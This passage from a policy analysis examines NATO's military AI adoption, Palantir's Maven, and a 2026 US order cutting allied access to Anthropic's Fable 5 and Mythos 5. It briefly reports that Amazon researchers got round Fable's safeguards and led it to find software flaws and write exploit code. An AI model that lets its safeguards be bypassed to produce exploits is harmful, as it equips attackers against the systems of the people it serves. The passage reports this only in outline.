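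Sceptics can reply that the rules mostly bind governments that would have been careful anyway. Laura Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, told Euronews (2026) that a human always makes the final decision in the AI-enabled weapons European forces are investing in. If Europeans already worked this way, signing in A Coruña required little change from them. The government with the most advanced military AI stopped signing when the rules no longer suited it. This fits the earlier point that the least patient ally tends to set the common standard.

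The rules might even speed up adoption by making military AI more acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue similarly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering without its limits on risk, and that this helps them sell unproven systems to armed forces. In older fields such as nuclear power, engineers tested systems against a limit that society had accepted. The engineer Chauncey Starr, for example, proposed that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West do not discuss alliances, but NATO's principles have the same weakness. They call for reliability without specifying how often a system may fail, so a project manager can complete a self-assessment, describe the system as responsible and move on to deployment.

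NATO openly wants its members to be careful with AI and to adopt it quickly. Its review board is partly meant to build public trust, and its leaders have set a target of adopting new technologies within 24 months. An army that would have rejected an AI system as too controversial may accept it once it comes with agreed principles. Shared rules could therefore lead allies to test each system more and also to arm faster, because they put more systems into service.

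Purchasing records could help separate these effects. Germany endorsed the 2026 summit document, and Poland does not appear on the list of endorsers. If both bought the same American system, researchers could compare how long each tested it, what limits each placed on its use, and whether those limits changed after February 2026. Poland is closer to Russia and has other reasons to hurry, so changes within each country over time would be more informative than differences between the two.

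## Do burden-sharing and joint operations speed up military AI?

NATO lets its members decide how much testing an AI system needs, but it also asks them to spend more and buy faster, with targets for both since 2025.

### How much of the 5 per cent reaches AI?

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders promised to raise defence investment to 5 per cent of GDP a year by 2035. Under NATO's rules (NATO 2026), at least 3.5 per cent must go to core defence, which includes equipment, pensions and research, including on projects that fail. Up to 1.5 per cent can go to broader purposes such as protecting infrastructure, defending networks and encouraging innovation. Software for an army's drones would count as core defence, while a grant to an AI start-up could presumably count as encouraging innovation.

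*NATO summit in The Hague* (2025), an analysis from the Warsaw research centre OSW, describes the spending target as a compromise between American pressure, what Europeans could afford and what NATO's defence plans required. According to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026), allies are also spending more partly to fill gaps left by a declining American role. They are responding to Russia as well, so the higher budgets do not show how much of the increase is due to the alliance itself.

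European allies and Canada spent nearly 20 per cent more on defence in 2025 than in 2024 after inflation, bringing the total to 2.3 per cent of their combined GDP. In its *Defence Investment Update* (2026), NATO expected five allies to reach the 3.5 per cent level in 2026 and seventeen to reach the 1.5 per cent level. The second target may be easier partly because it is vague. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* notes that NATO named only general categories, although 1.5 per cent of the members' combined GDP is more than $800 billion. Spain says it will stay at 2.1 per cent on defence, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO adopts new 5% GDP defence spending target at The Hague summit*.

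These totals do not show how much allies spend on AI, because NATO's definition of defence spending has no separate category for it. If European allies and Canada kept AI at a constant share of their core defence budgets, raising those budgets from 2.3 to 3.5 per cent of GDP would increase their military AI spending by about half, before any economic growth. That share could change, because AI competes for money with ammunition, pensions and air defence. At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies promised more than $40 billion over five years for defences against drones, according to NATO (2026).

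AI software costs much less than that. In November 2026 Poland bought the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System for its own forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, puts the contract at $300 million, about 0.05 per cent of what European allies and Canada spent on defence in 2025. At that price, a lack of money probably didn't keep most allies from buying such software earlier. Slow purchasing and reluctant users are likelier obstacles, and larger budgets do little to fix either.

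### The 24-month target

The leaders at The Hague also endorsed NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which is meant to speed up purchasing. Under the plan, armed forces should generally have a new technology in service within 24 months of identifying a need for it. About 3 of those months are for studying the market and 12 for testing and integration, which leaves 9 for everything else, including the contract. The plan also calls for officials to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks". Allies that choose to take part could buy a product that one of them has already selected in a competition, without holding a new one.

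The stated purpose is to win "the technology adoption race", since NATO's competitors are getting better at putting new technology into service. A NATO official also told Euronews that "we are in what we call a tech race." On this account, NATO is racing for capability as well as modernising.

However, the plan binds allies only weakly. Each ally is responsible for carrying it out, and most of the deadlines apply only "in general". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, had wanted at least 25 per cent of common allied budgets to go to emerging technologies such as AI. The plan includes only a promise of "adequate resources". In UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*, a NATO official called the 24-month target achievable. By the Ankara summit, pilot projects for testing and cataloguing new products were under way, but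 the update NATO published there does not give the number of products that had met the deadline.

In *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, NATO leaders made a more direct commitment on AI, writing that they were "developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models". A warfighting cloud would let allied forces store data and run software on shared computing facilities. The declaration gives no budget or date for the cloud and does not name the models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that access to the most capable American models was in dispute at the time. NATO also published a list of five military needs to guide innovators: stronger land forces, air and missile defence, long-range strikes, medical evacuation and logistics. AI could help with all five, but it is not listed as a priority of its own.

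### NATO buys Maven

Maven, NATO's clearest case of fast adoption, began before the action plan. It grew out of a Pentagon project, launched in 2017, to recognise objects in surveillance footage. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, Google was the first contractor but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir's version combines data from many military systems to help staff follow events and plan operations.

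The table gives a timeline of NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The dates come from Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*, reports by the defence publisher Janes, and Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. The first date is an estimate, because the sources give only the length of the purchase, six months.

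| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About September 2024 | NATO states its requirement |
| 25 March 2025 | NATO completes the purchase |
| May 2025 | NATO plans to have the system in use |
| March 2026 | The command at Brunssum, in the Netherlands, has it; the one at Norfolk, Virginia, is due to get it in April or May |
| 22 June 2026 | The system reaches full operational capability, with accreditation for classified networks |

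The process took about 21 months, slightly less than the plan's limit. Buying was faster than getting from the contract to full capability, which took 15 months.

Task Force Maven, a group at NATO's military headquarters, is responsible for the rollout. Its director, the American colonel Arnel David, also led an AI wargame at Oxford Brookes University in November 2026. Staff use the system to design and run exercises, according to Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026). They also use it to track Russian troops, according to a report in *The Times* cited in 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*.

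NATO membership probably helped Maven spread. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that American commands around the world already relied on it. A NATO representative told Janes that it was active in nine member countries. All 32 members now have access through NATO, including some that might never have bought such a system. Poland then ordered its own, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). A country that expects to fight under NATO command has an obvious reason to use the same software as NATO's headquarters. But Poland also borders Russia and Ukraine, and might have bought something similar without an alliance.

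### Haves and have-nots

Five years before NATO bought Maven, Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that AI would make alliances harder to run because some members would have it and others would not. In the 1999 air war over Kosovo, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons and little training in using them, so a few allies carried most of the burden. If AI became as important as those weapons, the better-equipped members might again carry more than the others and resent it.

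Lin-Greenberg cites a ranking of governments' readiness to use AI that put Britain, Germany and the United States well ahead of Spain, Turkey and Montenegro. Countries' records on military AI in 2026 fit that ranking less neatly. Turkey exports drones with growing autonomy, according to Bego's Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026). Germany has the money and the engineers, but its armed forces do not use Palantir's software, even though the company says that neither it nor the American government could switch off NATO's system (Seyfferth, *Palantir versichert Europa*, 2026). An alliance member can therefore be a "have-not" by choice. Lin-Greenberg allowed for this, citing a survey in which 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans.

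The predicted resentment over AI has not been prominent. According to ICDS, President Trump complained before the Ankara summit about allies' lack of support for his war, not about their AI capability. NATO's shared Maven system may also narrow the gap between allies, because small members can use it without developing their own.

Lin-Greenberg's point about data has held up better. Allies usually give each other finished intelligence reports, which hide how they got the information. An AI system that recognises missile sites has to learn from many raw images, and technical details in those images can reveal what a satellite can see. Governments may also fear leaks. During the Vietnam War, American officials hesitated to share intelligence with South Vietnam because they feared that communist sympathisers would pass it on. Allies also store their data in different formats, and a contractor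 may control the data its sensors collect. If allies do pool their data, an enemy could insert false images through whichever ally has the worst security.

Maven's accreditation for classified networks removed one obstacle, but members with access to the software don't have to put their own data into it. When NATO announced the system's full capability, its assistant secretary general Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe spoke of sharing data "while respecting national sovereignty" (NATO, 2026). Each government presumably still decides what to share. Secrecy also hinders suppliers. The action plan suggests that allies open some test facilities at an unclassified level so that newer companies can take part.

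The last prediction was that AI would leave allies less time to decide together. In Lin-Greenberg's example, a rival starts moving its missile launchers out of their bases during a crisis. The allies may disagree about how to respond, but they have to decide before the launchers disappear.

Whether AI shortens that discussion depends on who uses it. Suppose the launchers will be out of sight in six hours and analysts need four hours to notice the movement. The allies then have two hours to talk. If AI lets the analysts notice after one hour, the allies have five. But if the rival also uses AI and disperses its launchers in three hours, the allies again have only two hours. Lin-Greenberg concentrates on the pressure that faster warning creates, but the allies need that warning to have the discussion at all. No crisis has tested this yet.

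### Is an alliance of 32 a brake by accident?

Many things slow NATO down that nobody intended as restraint. NATO has fallen behind some of its own members in moving to cloud computing, according to a Romanian commander cited in *Nato struggle to keep up with allies' cloud adoption* (Hill, 2026). Colonel David told Forces News in November 2026 that admirals and generals supported Maven, but that many officers of his own rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint" (*Melting the frozen middle*). This resistance is inside headquarters, so Lin-Greenberg's division between countries does not account for it.

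This friction slows NATO's shared systems much more than it slows the members. NATO's technology agency was seeking about €2.7 billion in business over two years, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026). Per year, that is roughly a thousandth of the allies' core defence spending, which NATO estimates at more than $1.4 trillion for 2025. Members develop nearly all their military capabilities themselves and do not have to wait for the slowest ally, and nine of them had Maven before NATO did.

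Delays also don't necessarily make military AI safer. A year of security checks might, but a year that engineers spend converting incompatible files does not. If the alliance unintentionally slows military AI, the effect is weak, and NATO's leaders are trying to remove the delays.

AUKUS shows how much difference a smaller group makes. Only Australia, Britain and the United States have to agree on work under Pillar II, which covers AI and other advanced technologies. In April 2023 they tested drones and ground vehicles together in Britain, using them to search for military targets. Engineers retrained the AI models while the drones were flying, and the countries exchanged models. That December, the partners announced that they would run common algorithms on aircraft such as the P-8A, which hunts submarines, to process one another's sonar data.

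These involve closer technical sharing than access to a common software package does. But the trial was a demonstration rather than operational use, and even three close partners struggled with their own rules. The United States did not broadly exempt Australia and Britain from its arms export licences until August 2024, almost three years after the partnership began, and it excluded some technologies from the exemption. Secrecy and export law seem to affect the pace of cooperation more than the number of members does. Japan, which is not a member, also hopes to use Pillar II to promote its own military technology, according to Bego.

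### Using models and building better ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the military use of existing AI rather than the development of more capable models. Maven combines data and software, and the promise in the Ankara declaration is only to adopt models.

NATO's cyberdefence works the same way. DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) report in *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* that its spending has risen tenfold. NATO also uses AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) puts the new annual total in the hundreds of millions of dollars and describes a programme in which NATO uses OpenAI's models to find software flaws. Ellermann-Kingombe explained the increase by saying that attackers with AI might exploit a newly discovered flaw within hours or minutes, when they once needed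 years.

Such contracts are too small to drive frontier development. Large American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, according to Bego. If NATO paid them its whole cyberdefence budget, it would add less than 0.5 per cent to that sum. The United States' own spending matters more. The Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, though much of that was presumably for ordinary computing services.

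Bego divides the AI race into three races: to build the most advanced models, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Middle powers have a better chance in the second and third. Military spending could help them because governments can be the first large customers that young companies need to grow, as the Pentagon was for Silicon Valley. Engineers who gather around defence projects may also start civilian companies later, and countries at war learn quickly what works. Israel's AI industry ranks seventh in the world by one measure, although its economy ranks 29th.

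Europe shows some signs of this. By some estimates, venture capital investment in AI with both civilian and military uses grew by about 80 per cent in the European Union between 2024 and 2025. But it started from a low base, European companies still struggle to raise large sums at later stages, and investment in American defence technology is about three times that in NATO's European members combined. Bego calls the paper's scenarios speculative and leaves out the possibility of human-level AI, which would make the race to build the best model matter much more.

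If Bego is right, burden-sharing will increase the number of countries with serious military AI industries without necessarily bringing any of them to the frontier. It could also make it harder for allies to fight together, and reduce what the alliance gets from each of them, because countries that want control over their own technology may build systems that do not connect. China's army is also adopting existing models, and has used those of the Chinese company DeepSeek in experiments with autonomous drones.

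### Has haste cut testing?

No documented case clearly shows an ally skipping safety tests to meet a NATO deadline. The closest is Maven, which NATO planned to have in use in May 2025. In April, an official told Janes that NATO would demonstrate the system at its main interoperability exercise in the second quarter, but would not officially test it alongside other systems there, "for technical reasons". Headquarters could therefore start using Maven without this check on how well it worked with other allied equipment.

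That does not prove carelessness. The exercise tests whether systems can exchange data, not whether an AI model identifies a tank correctly. American forces had also used Maven for years. NATO did not grant full security accreditation until June 2026, so it evidently did not waive every check to move faster.

The action plan creates a more general risk that testing will be cut short, because its 12 months cover both testing and integration. If connecting a new system to existing equipment takes eight months, only four are left for finding its faults, unless the two jobs overlap. The plan tries to compensate with more test ranges and with "innovation badges" for products that have passed trials. A badge could spare a small country tests it could not afford, but it could also give false confidence, since a drone that did well over the Baltic may behave differently in the mountains of eastern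 Turkey.

Pressure could come from companies as well as deadlines. Bego warns that governments and AI companies that depend on each other may feel pushed to remove safeguards and rush systems into use. The same paper also gives evidence that speed can improve a weapon. Ukrainian engineers change their drones in response to events at the front, and several reports found that the resulting drones routinely outperform Western systems developed more slowly. Soldiers suffer from the failures along the way, but a bad drone usually fails by itself, while a fault in software that 32 countries share could mislead all of their commanders at once.

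## What did allies do when Washington cut off its strongest AI models?

Allies that share an AI system depend on the same supplier, and in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could make an American supplier cut off access. For 18 days it barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from the two strongest models of the American company Anthropic. This was the closest test so far of whether fear of abandonment makes allies build their own AI. The threat from Russia and China changed little between 12 and 30 June, so any change in allied behaviour is easier to attribute to Washington. But the test was short, and many allied AI programmes were already under way when it began.

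### Access before the order

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could repair their systems before attackers found the same weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Other governments wanted the model for their own defence and feared its misuse. Stanciuc reports that during a government test, the model found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it, and EU institutions openly demanded access.

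In early June, Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the *Financial Times*, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among them. It also lists India and Switzerland, which have no defence treaty with the United States, and New Zealand, which lost its American security guarantee in 1986. Most of the new members ran infrastructure that many others relied on, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Access depended on Anthropic's judgement and Washington's consent, and no ally had a treaty right to it.

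### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected defenders of computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

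Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company was switching off both models for everyone. Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Its older models stayed available. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that the order covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, while two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the earlier preview version.

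Allied governments had little reason to expect this. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licences for AI models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Letters of this kind usually restrict sales to particular customers, often in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter treated it as one, although Congress was still considering a bill to let the department do so.

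Two sources give different reasons for the order, though both could be true. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributes the order to a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

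Anthropic, which was defending its own product, tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that several weaker ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. If it was right, anyone using a Chinese model already had access to the specific behaviour that alarmed Washington. Allies had also lost access to everything else the two new models could do.

### Trusted partners

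G7 leaders met in the French resort of Evian three days after the order. Delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models. They spoke mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies. A country on the list could decide which of its banks and agencies used a model, but if the list named companies, each ally's government would have to ask Washington to add more.

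French President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz hoped for close coordination with Washington but added that Europe had to catch up (The National, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*).

Allies who came to the summit to ask for the models got no agreement on access. The leaders did promise to share data and common standards for evaluating AI, and they asked finance officials and cybersecurity experts to study the risks of frontier models.

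Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June, nine days after the summit, Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described the recipients as a set of US organisations, so the phrase had a narrower meaning than it had at the summit. On the same day, OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to a small group at the government's request, which extended the restriction beyond one company.

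On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the order entirely, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company had also promised the US government earlier access to its most capable new models for testing. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access later, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

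Allied pressure may have helped end the restrictions, but the public record supports other causes more strongly. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick attributes the withdrawal to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands. An American customer with employees in Canada had also sued to overturn the order, and Anthropic was losing business at home. To credit the allies, historians would need evidence that, before Macron and the others objected, Washington had planned to keep the order in place.

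### Two reversals over Britain

When NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the strongest version of the model was still limited to American users. Anthropic was negotiating with the US government to give its foreign partners access. Stanciuc describes European governments as frustrated, wanting access while also building their own military AI, although the official programme barely mentioned the subject. The United States was therefore deciding who could use the most powerful of the models that the whole alliance had promised to adopt.

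The government's control then became more regular but no more transparent. By mid-July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). In August officials completed a framework for cooperation before models are released but decided not to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders still could not tell whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Even American companies were confused about how to become trusted partners, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

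In September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the AI Security Institute in Britain, a close US ally, until the US government had tested them. The institute had tested leading models before release since 2023, by voluntary agreement with the companies, and had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies and this has been our policy". Anthropic had already withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

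Less than three weeks later, the administration dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American companies could again give Britain early access. The report gives no reason for the change. Because the framework remains secret, Britain's access seems to depend on the administration's current attitude, and no ally is known to have a lasting guarantee of access.

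### What was new after June?

Headlines after the order suggested that allies were rushing to build their own AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) describes the order as igniting ambitions for "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI a country depends on. The same sentence says that these ambitions had been "smoldering" already, and the dates support this. The main national programmes all began earlier:

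| Government | Programme | Announced | Size or aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | GENIAC | February 2024 | Help with computing costs for companies training models |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | 2024 | Up to C$2 billion |
| European Union | InvestAI | February 2025 | Raise €200 billion, of which €20 billion for large computing centres |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit | 2025 | Up to £500 million |
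| South Korea | National foundation models | 2025 | Five teams chosen in August 2025 |

These are announced amounts. The European figure in particular is a target for combined public and private investment, and some of the money may never arrive.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars towards independence from the United States. Some of that money has little to do with frontier models. One of Bitter's examples is PROQCIMA, a French programme to build quantum computers that started in 2024. Bitter also writes that the order accelerated an existing desire for independence in the G7. The heads of leading AI companies from every member country attended the summit's technology session, alongside the heads of the large American laboratories.

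Europe's computing centres are the best place to look for acceleration. By the Evian summit, five days after the order, the European Commission had already presented plans for "gigafactories" and proposed laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies. It must have started drafting them before the order. In November, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) that the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, expected seven gigafactories at a cost of about €30 billion. In February 2025 the Commission had spoken of €20 billion for four or five. The later figure is about 50% higher, though the two may not count the same things and some of the growth probably came before June.

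Even the larger sum would not pay for a competitor to the American companies. It is about a tenth of what they invested in 2025 alone, by the estimate Bego cites, and Europe would spread it over several years. Von der Leyen put the cost of wider technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more.

A week after the order, The News International reported that the French and German intelligence agencies "now partner with European companies". These partnerships probably began before the order, since an intelligence agency can hardly choose, vet and contract a supplier in seven days. The plan for closer cooperation between the EU and Canada is more likely to be a new development. In October, both were looking for more bargaining power and for alternatives to American AI.

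Five months is too short to judge spending, because most governments set budgets once a year and a data centre takes longer than that to build. By December no American ally had a model to match the best American ones. The order appears to have strengthened the political case for existing plans and perhaps enlarged a few.

This roughly matches the earlier example, in which a junior ally wanted 4 units of defence and feared that its patron would send nothing. Suppose the ally put that risk at 5 per cent before June and 15 per cent afterwards. Its own purchases would rise from 0.3 units to 0.9, nearly three times as much but still less than a quarter of what it would buy alone. The example does not fit AI in one respect, because a state can buy weapons in small quantities but cannot get a quarter of a frontier model's usefulness for a quarter of its price. It may get a model that translates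 documents well enough but cannot find software flaws as Mythos does.

### What the EU got from Pax Silica

At the end of June, while Fable was still offline or only just returning, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American project whose partners aim to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other inputs to AI without depending on China. Many of its members are American allies, but Pax Silica is not itself an alliance.

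Europe had something to offer because Washington wanted its support on minerals and the most advanced chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML. France at first objected to membership. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that France gave way after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American controls on exports such as ASML's machines. In Washington, the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, first asked for a guarantee of access to American chips and models, but returned without even an informal promise.

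The EU kept its freedom to decide where ASML's machines go, which is its strongest means of pressure in any later negotiation. The outcome was therefore not a plain defeat, even though it came within weeks of the order. An ally that had agreed to follow every American export rule would have less to withhold the next time Washington cut off a model. European governments would probably never use that pressure, though, because the customers they might threaten supply the chips that their own computing centres need.

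In November, the United States and eight partners reached a further agreement to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Its reported purpose is to protect technology from China, which is different from guaranteeing the partners access to it.

### Was there a kill switch?

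European politicians had worried for years that Washington might use a "kill switch" by ordering American companies to stop serving a country that displeased it. Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) treated the June order as confirmation of that fear.

Reiners thinks the fear is overblown. In this account, officials hastily used export controls, the only tool they had, to respond to a reported security flaw. A government that wanted to coerce its allies would have better means than forcing some of its most valuable companies to shut down services. The events of June support this view. The order named no ally, came with no demands on any, and took the models away from Americans as well.

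The government's existing dispute with Anthropic also makes it less likely that the order was part of a plan against allies. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting that decision in court. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the order as a letter without clear standards, based on disputed technical facts and personal conflicts.

But an ally deciding whether to rely on American AI has to consider more than Washington's motive. Losing software harms a hospital just as much when the cause is a quarrel in another capital as when the cut-off is meant as punishment. Accidental cut-offs may even be harder to deal with, since the ally cannot prevent the next one by behaving well.

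The September request fits the argument about haste less well because it concerned only one allied government's testers, no known flaw had prompted it, and an official called it standing policy. The aim was apparently to secure American systems first, not to coerce allies or react in panic. In July, Axios similarly described an administration that valued allies by their usefulness in winning the AI race. Reiners also wrote that American controls had only tightened since the G7 summit, but newspapers had reported the concession to Britain two days earlier. The record suggests that the US government puts its own needs first and often changes its mind. Allies can reasonably guard against that even if they don't believe Washington is plotting to coerce them.

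Reiners does not dismiss Europe's complaint either, and urges Washington to guarantee access because fear of another shutdown gives Europeans a reason to avoid American suppliers.

### Adopt, bargain or build

Commentators disagree about what allies should do next. The policy researcher Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argue that allies should adopt American AI and bargain over the terms. In their view, allies could not match the American laboratories soon, and a country that refused the best models while it tried would fall behind in everything the models improve. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, calls such integration vassalage. On this view, each hospital and ministry that comes to depend on an American model makes the next negotiation harder.

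The order damaged the case for adopting American AI at a bad time for Washington, which had set up a programme to export it. Ball said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the cut-off was imposed "arbitrarily and abruptly" and showed that the strategy behind this programme no longer mattered to decision-makers. Ball's two positions are consistent, because an ally can adopt a model and also ask for a contract that protects its supply. But such a contract would be hard to enforce, since a company that promises uninterrupted service will still obey an export order.

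Adoption and bargaining work together only while the ally has something the United States needs. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes advanced memory chips, and the EU has a large market. Smaller allies could act with them, which is presumably part of the appeal of an EU-Canada agreement. Caffarra's objection is stronger for a country that buys heavily and supplies nothing hard to replace.

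Leicht has also discussed a frontier laboratory shared by American allies. Several countries could together afford a model that none could build alone, but they would have to agree on where to put the computers, who could use the results and who could switch the service off. A Canadian ministry might trust a laboratory controlled from Paris only a little more than one controlled from California. The members would also still depend on American-designed chips, so Washington could slow the project down, although it could not suddenly take away a model that was already running on their own computers.

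For that last purpose, allies can download a Chinese model instead of building their own. Reiners expects the appeal of the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families to grow because they are cheap and offer an alternative to American suppliers. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a buyer can run a copy on its own machines and no foreign government can recall it. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best public American models in early December. That lag may matter much more to a team defending a power grid than to a tax office.

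Relying on Chinese models would replace one dependence with a milder one. China cannot withdraw a model that someone has downloaded, but its companies can stop publishing new ones. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). European policy is also moving away from reliance on China, as France and Germany want new powers to keep Chinese goods out of their markets. The evidence so far shows that Chinese models are available and attractive, but not that allied governments have moved sensitive work to them because of the June cutoff.

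The United States has not closed this route. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the unpublished US framework explicitly exempts open models after release, and officials were still negotiating separately over whether to restrict the use of Chinese open models.

### What each hedge would do to safety

A new allied laboratory does not necessarily make the leaders less careful. In the race model used earlier, the leader had a capability of 1.0, and a hostile rival at 0.6 limited the leader's safety level to 0.4. If an allied laboratory joins with an enmity of 0.5, the level chosen earlier for an ally that has lost trust, the leader has to lower its safety further only if the laboratory's capability exceeds 0.8. At 0.85, the leader's safety falls to 0.3. If the ally still trusted the United States, with an enmity of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.92.

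On these invented numbers, Europe's current hedging is close to harmless, because its laboratories are too far behind to worry an American company. A shared laboratory that reached the frontier after another quarrel over access would be more dangerous, because it would combine high capability with low trust. The same project could be fairly safe if Washington took part or at least exchanged test results with it.

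Buying from China could reduce the leader's safety even if no ally enters the race. If allied customers helped the rival improve from 0.6 to 0.65, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.35. The true effect may be smaller, because a free download earns its developer nothing directly. Open models also bring a different risk, because if someone discovers a dangerous use for one, its developer cannot repair or withdraw the copies that others hold. Every user reached Anthropic's Fable through services that the company could update. Allies resented this control in June, but it allowed Anthropic to add a new filter within weeks.

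Hedging as a bargaining tactic could help or harm, depending on what allies ask for. In Evian and the Pax Silica talks, they asked mainly for access. If they get it, fewer states will race, but, as noted earlier, American companies will have more money to speed up. Allies could also ask for notice before a cut-off or the right to test models before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that American unpredictability and protectionism hinder such cooperation, including the exchange of information about shared risks.

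Britain's institute is the most promising example of the second approach. It costs far less than a frontier laboratory and does not add a competitor to the race, yet it gives Britain knowledge that American companies have found useful before a release. If only Americans reviewed the models, there would be no second team that might catch what the first one missed. If Washington only wanted to review them first, the loss would depend on whether British testers still received each model early enough for a company to act on their findings.

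## Could a group of allies slow the race with China?

British testers can find a fault in an American model, but they cannot give its developer more time to fix it. Some American companies say that they can slow down only a little because Chinese companies are close behind. If the United States and its allies were much further ahead, they could perhaps test for longer and still finish first. The alliance would then let all its members be cautious with less risk of falling behind, without any ally having to restrain another.

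### The entente argument

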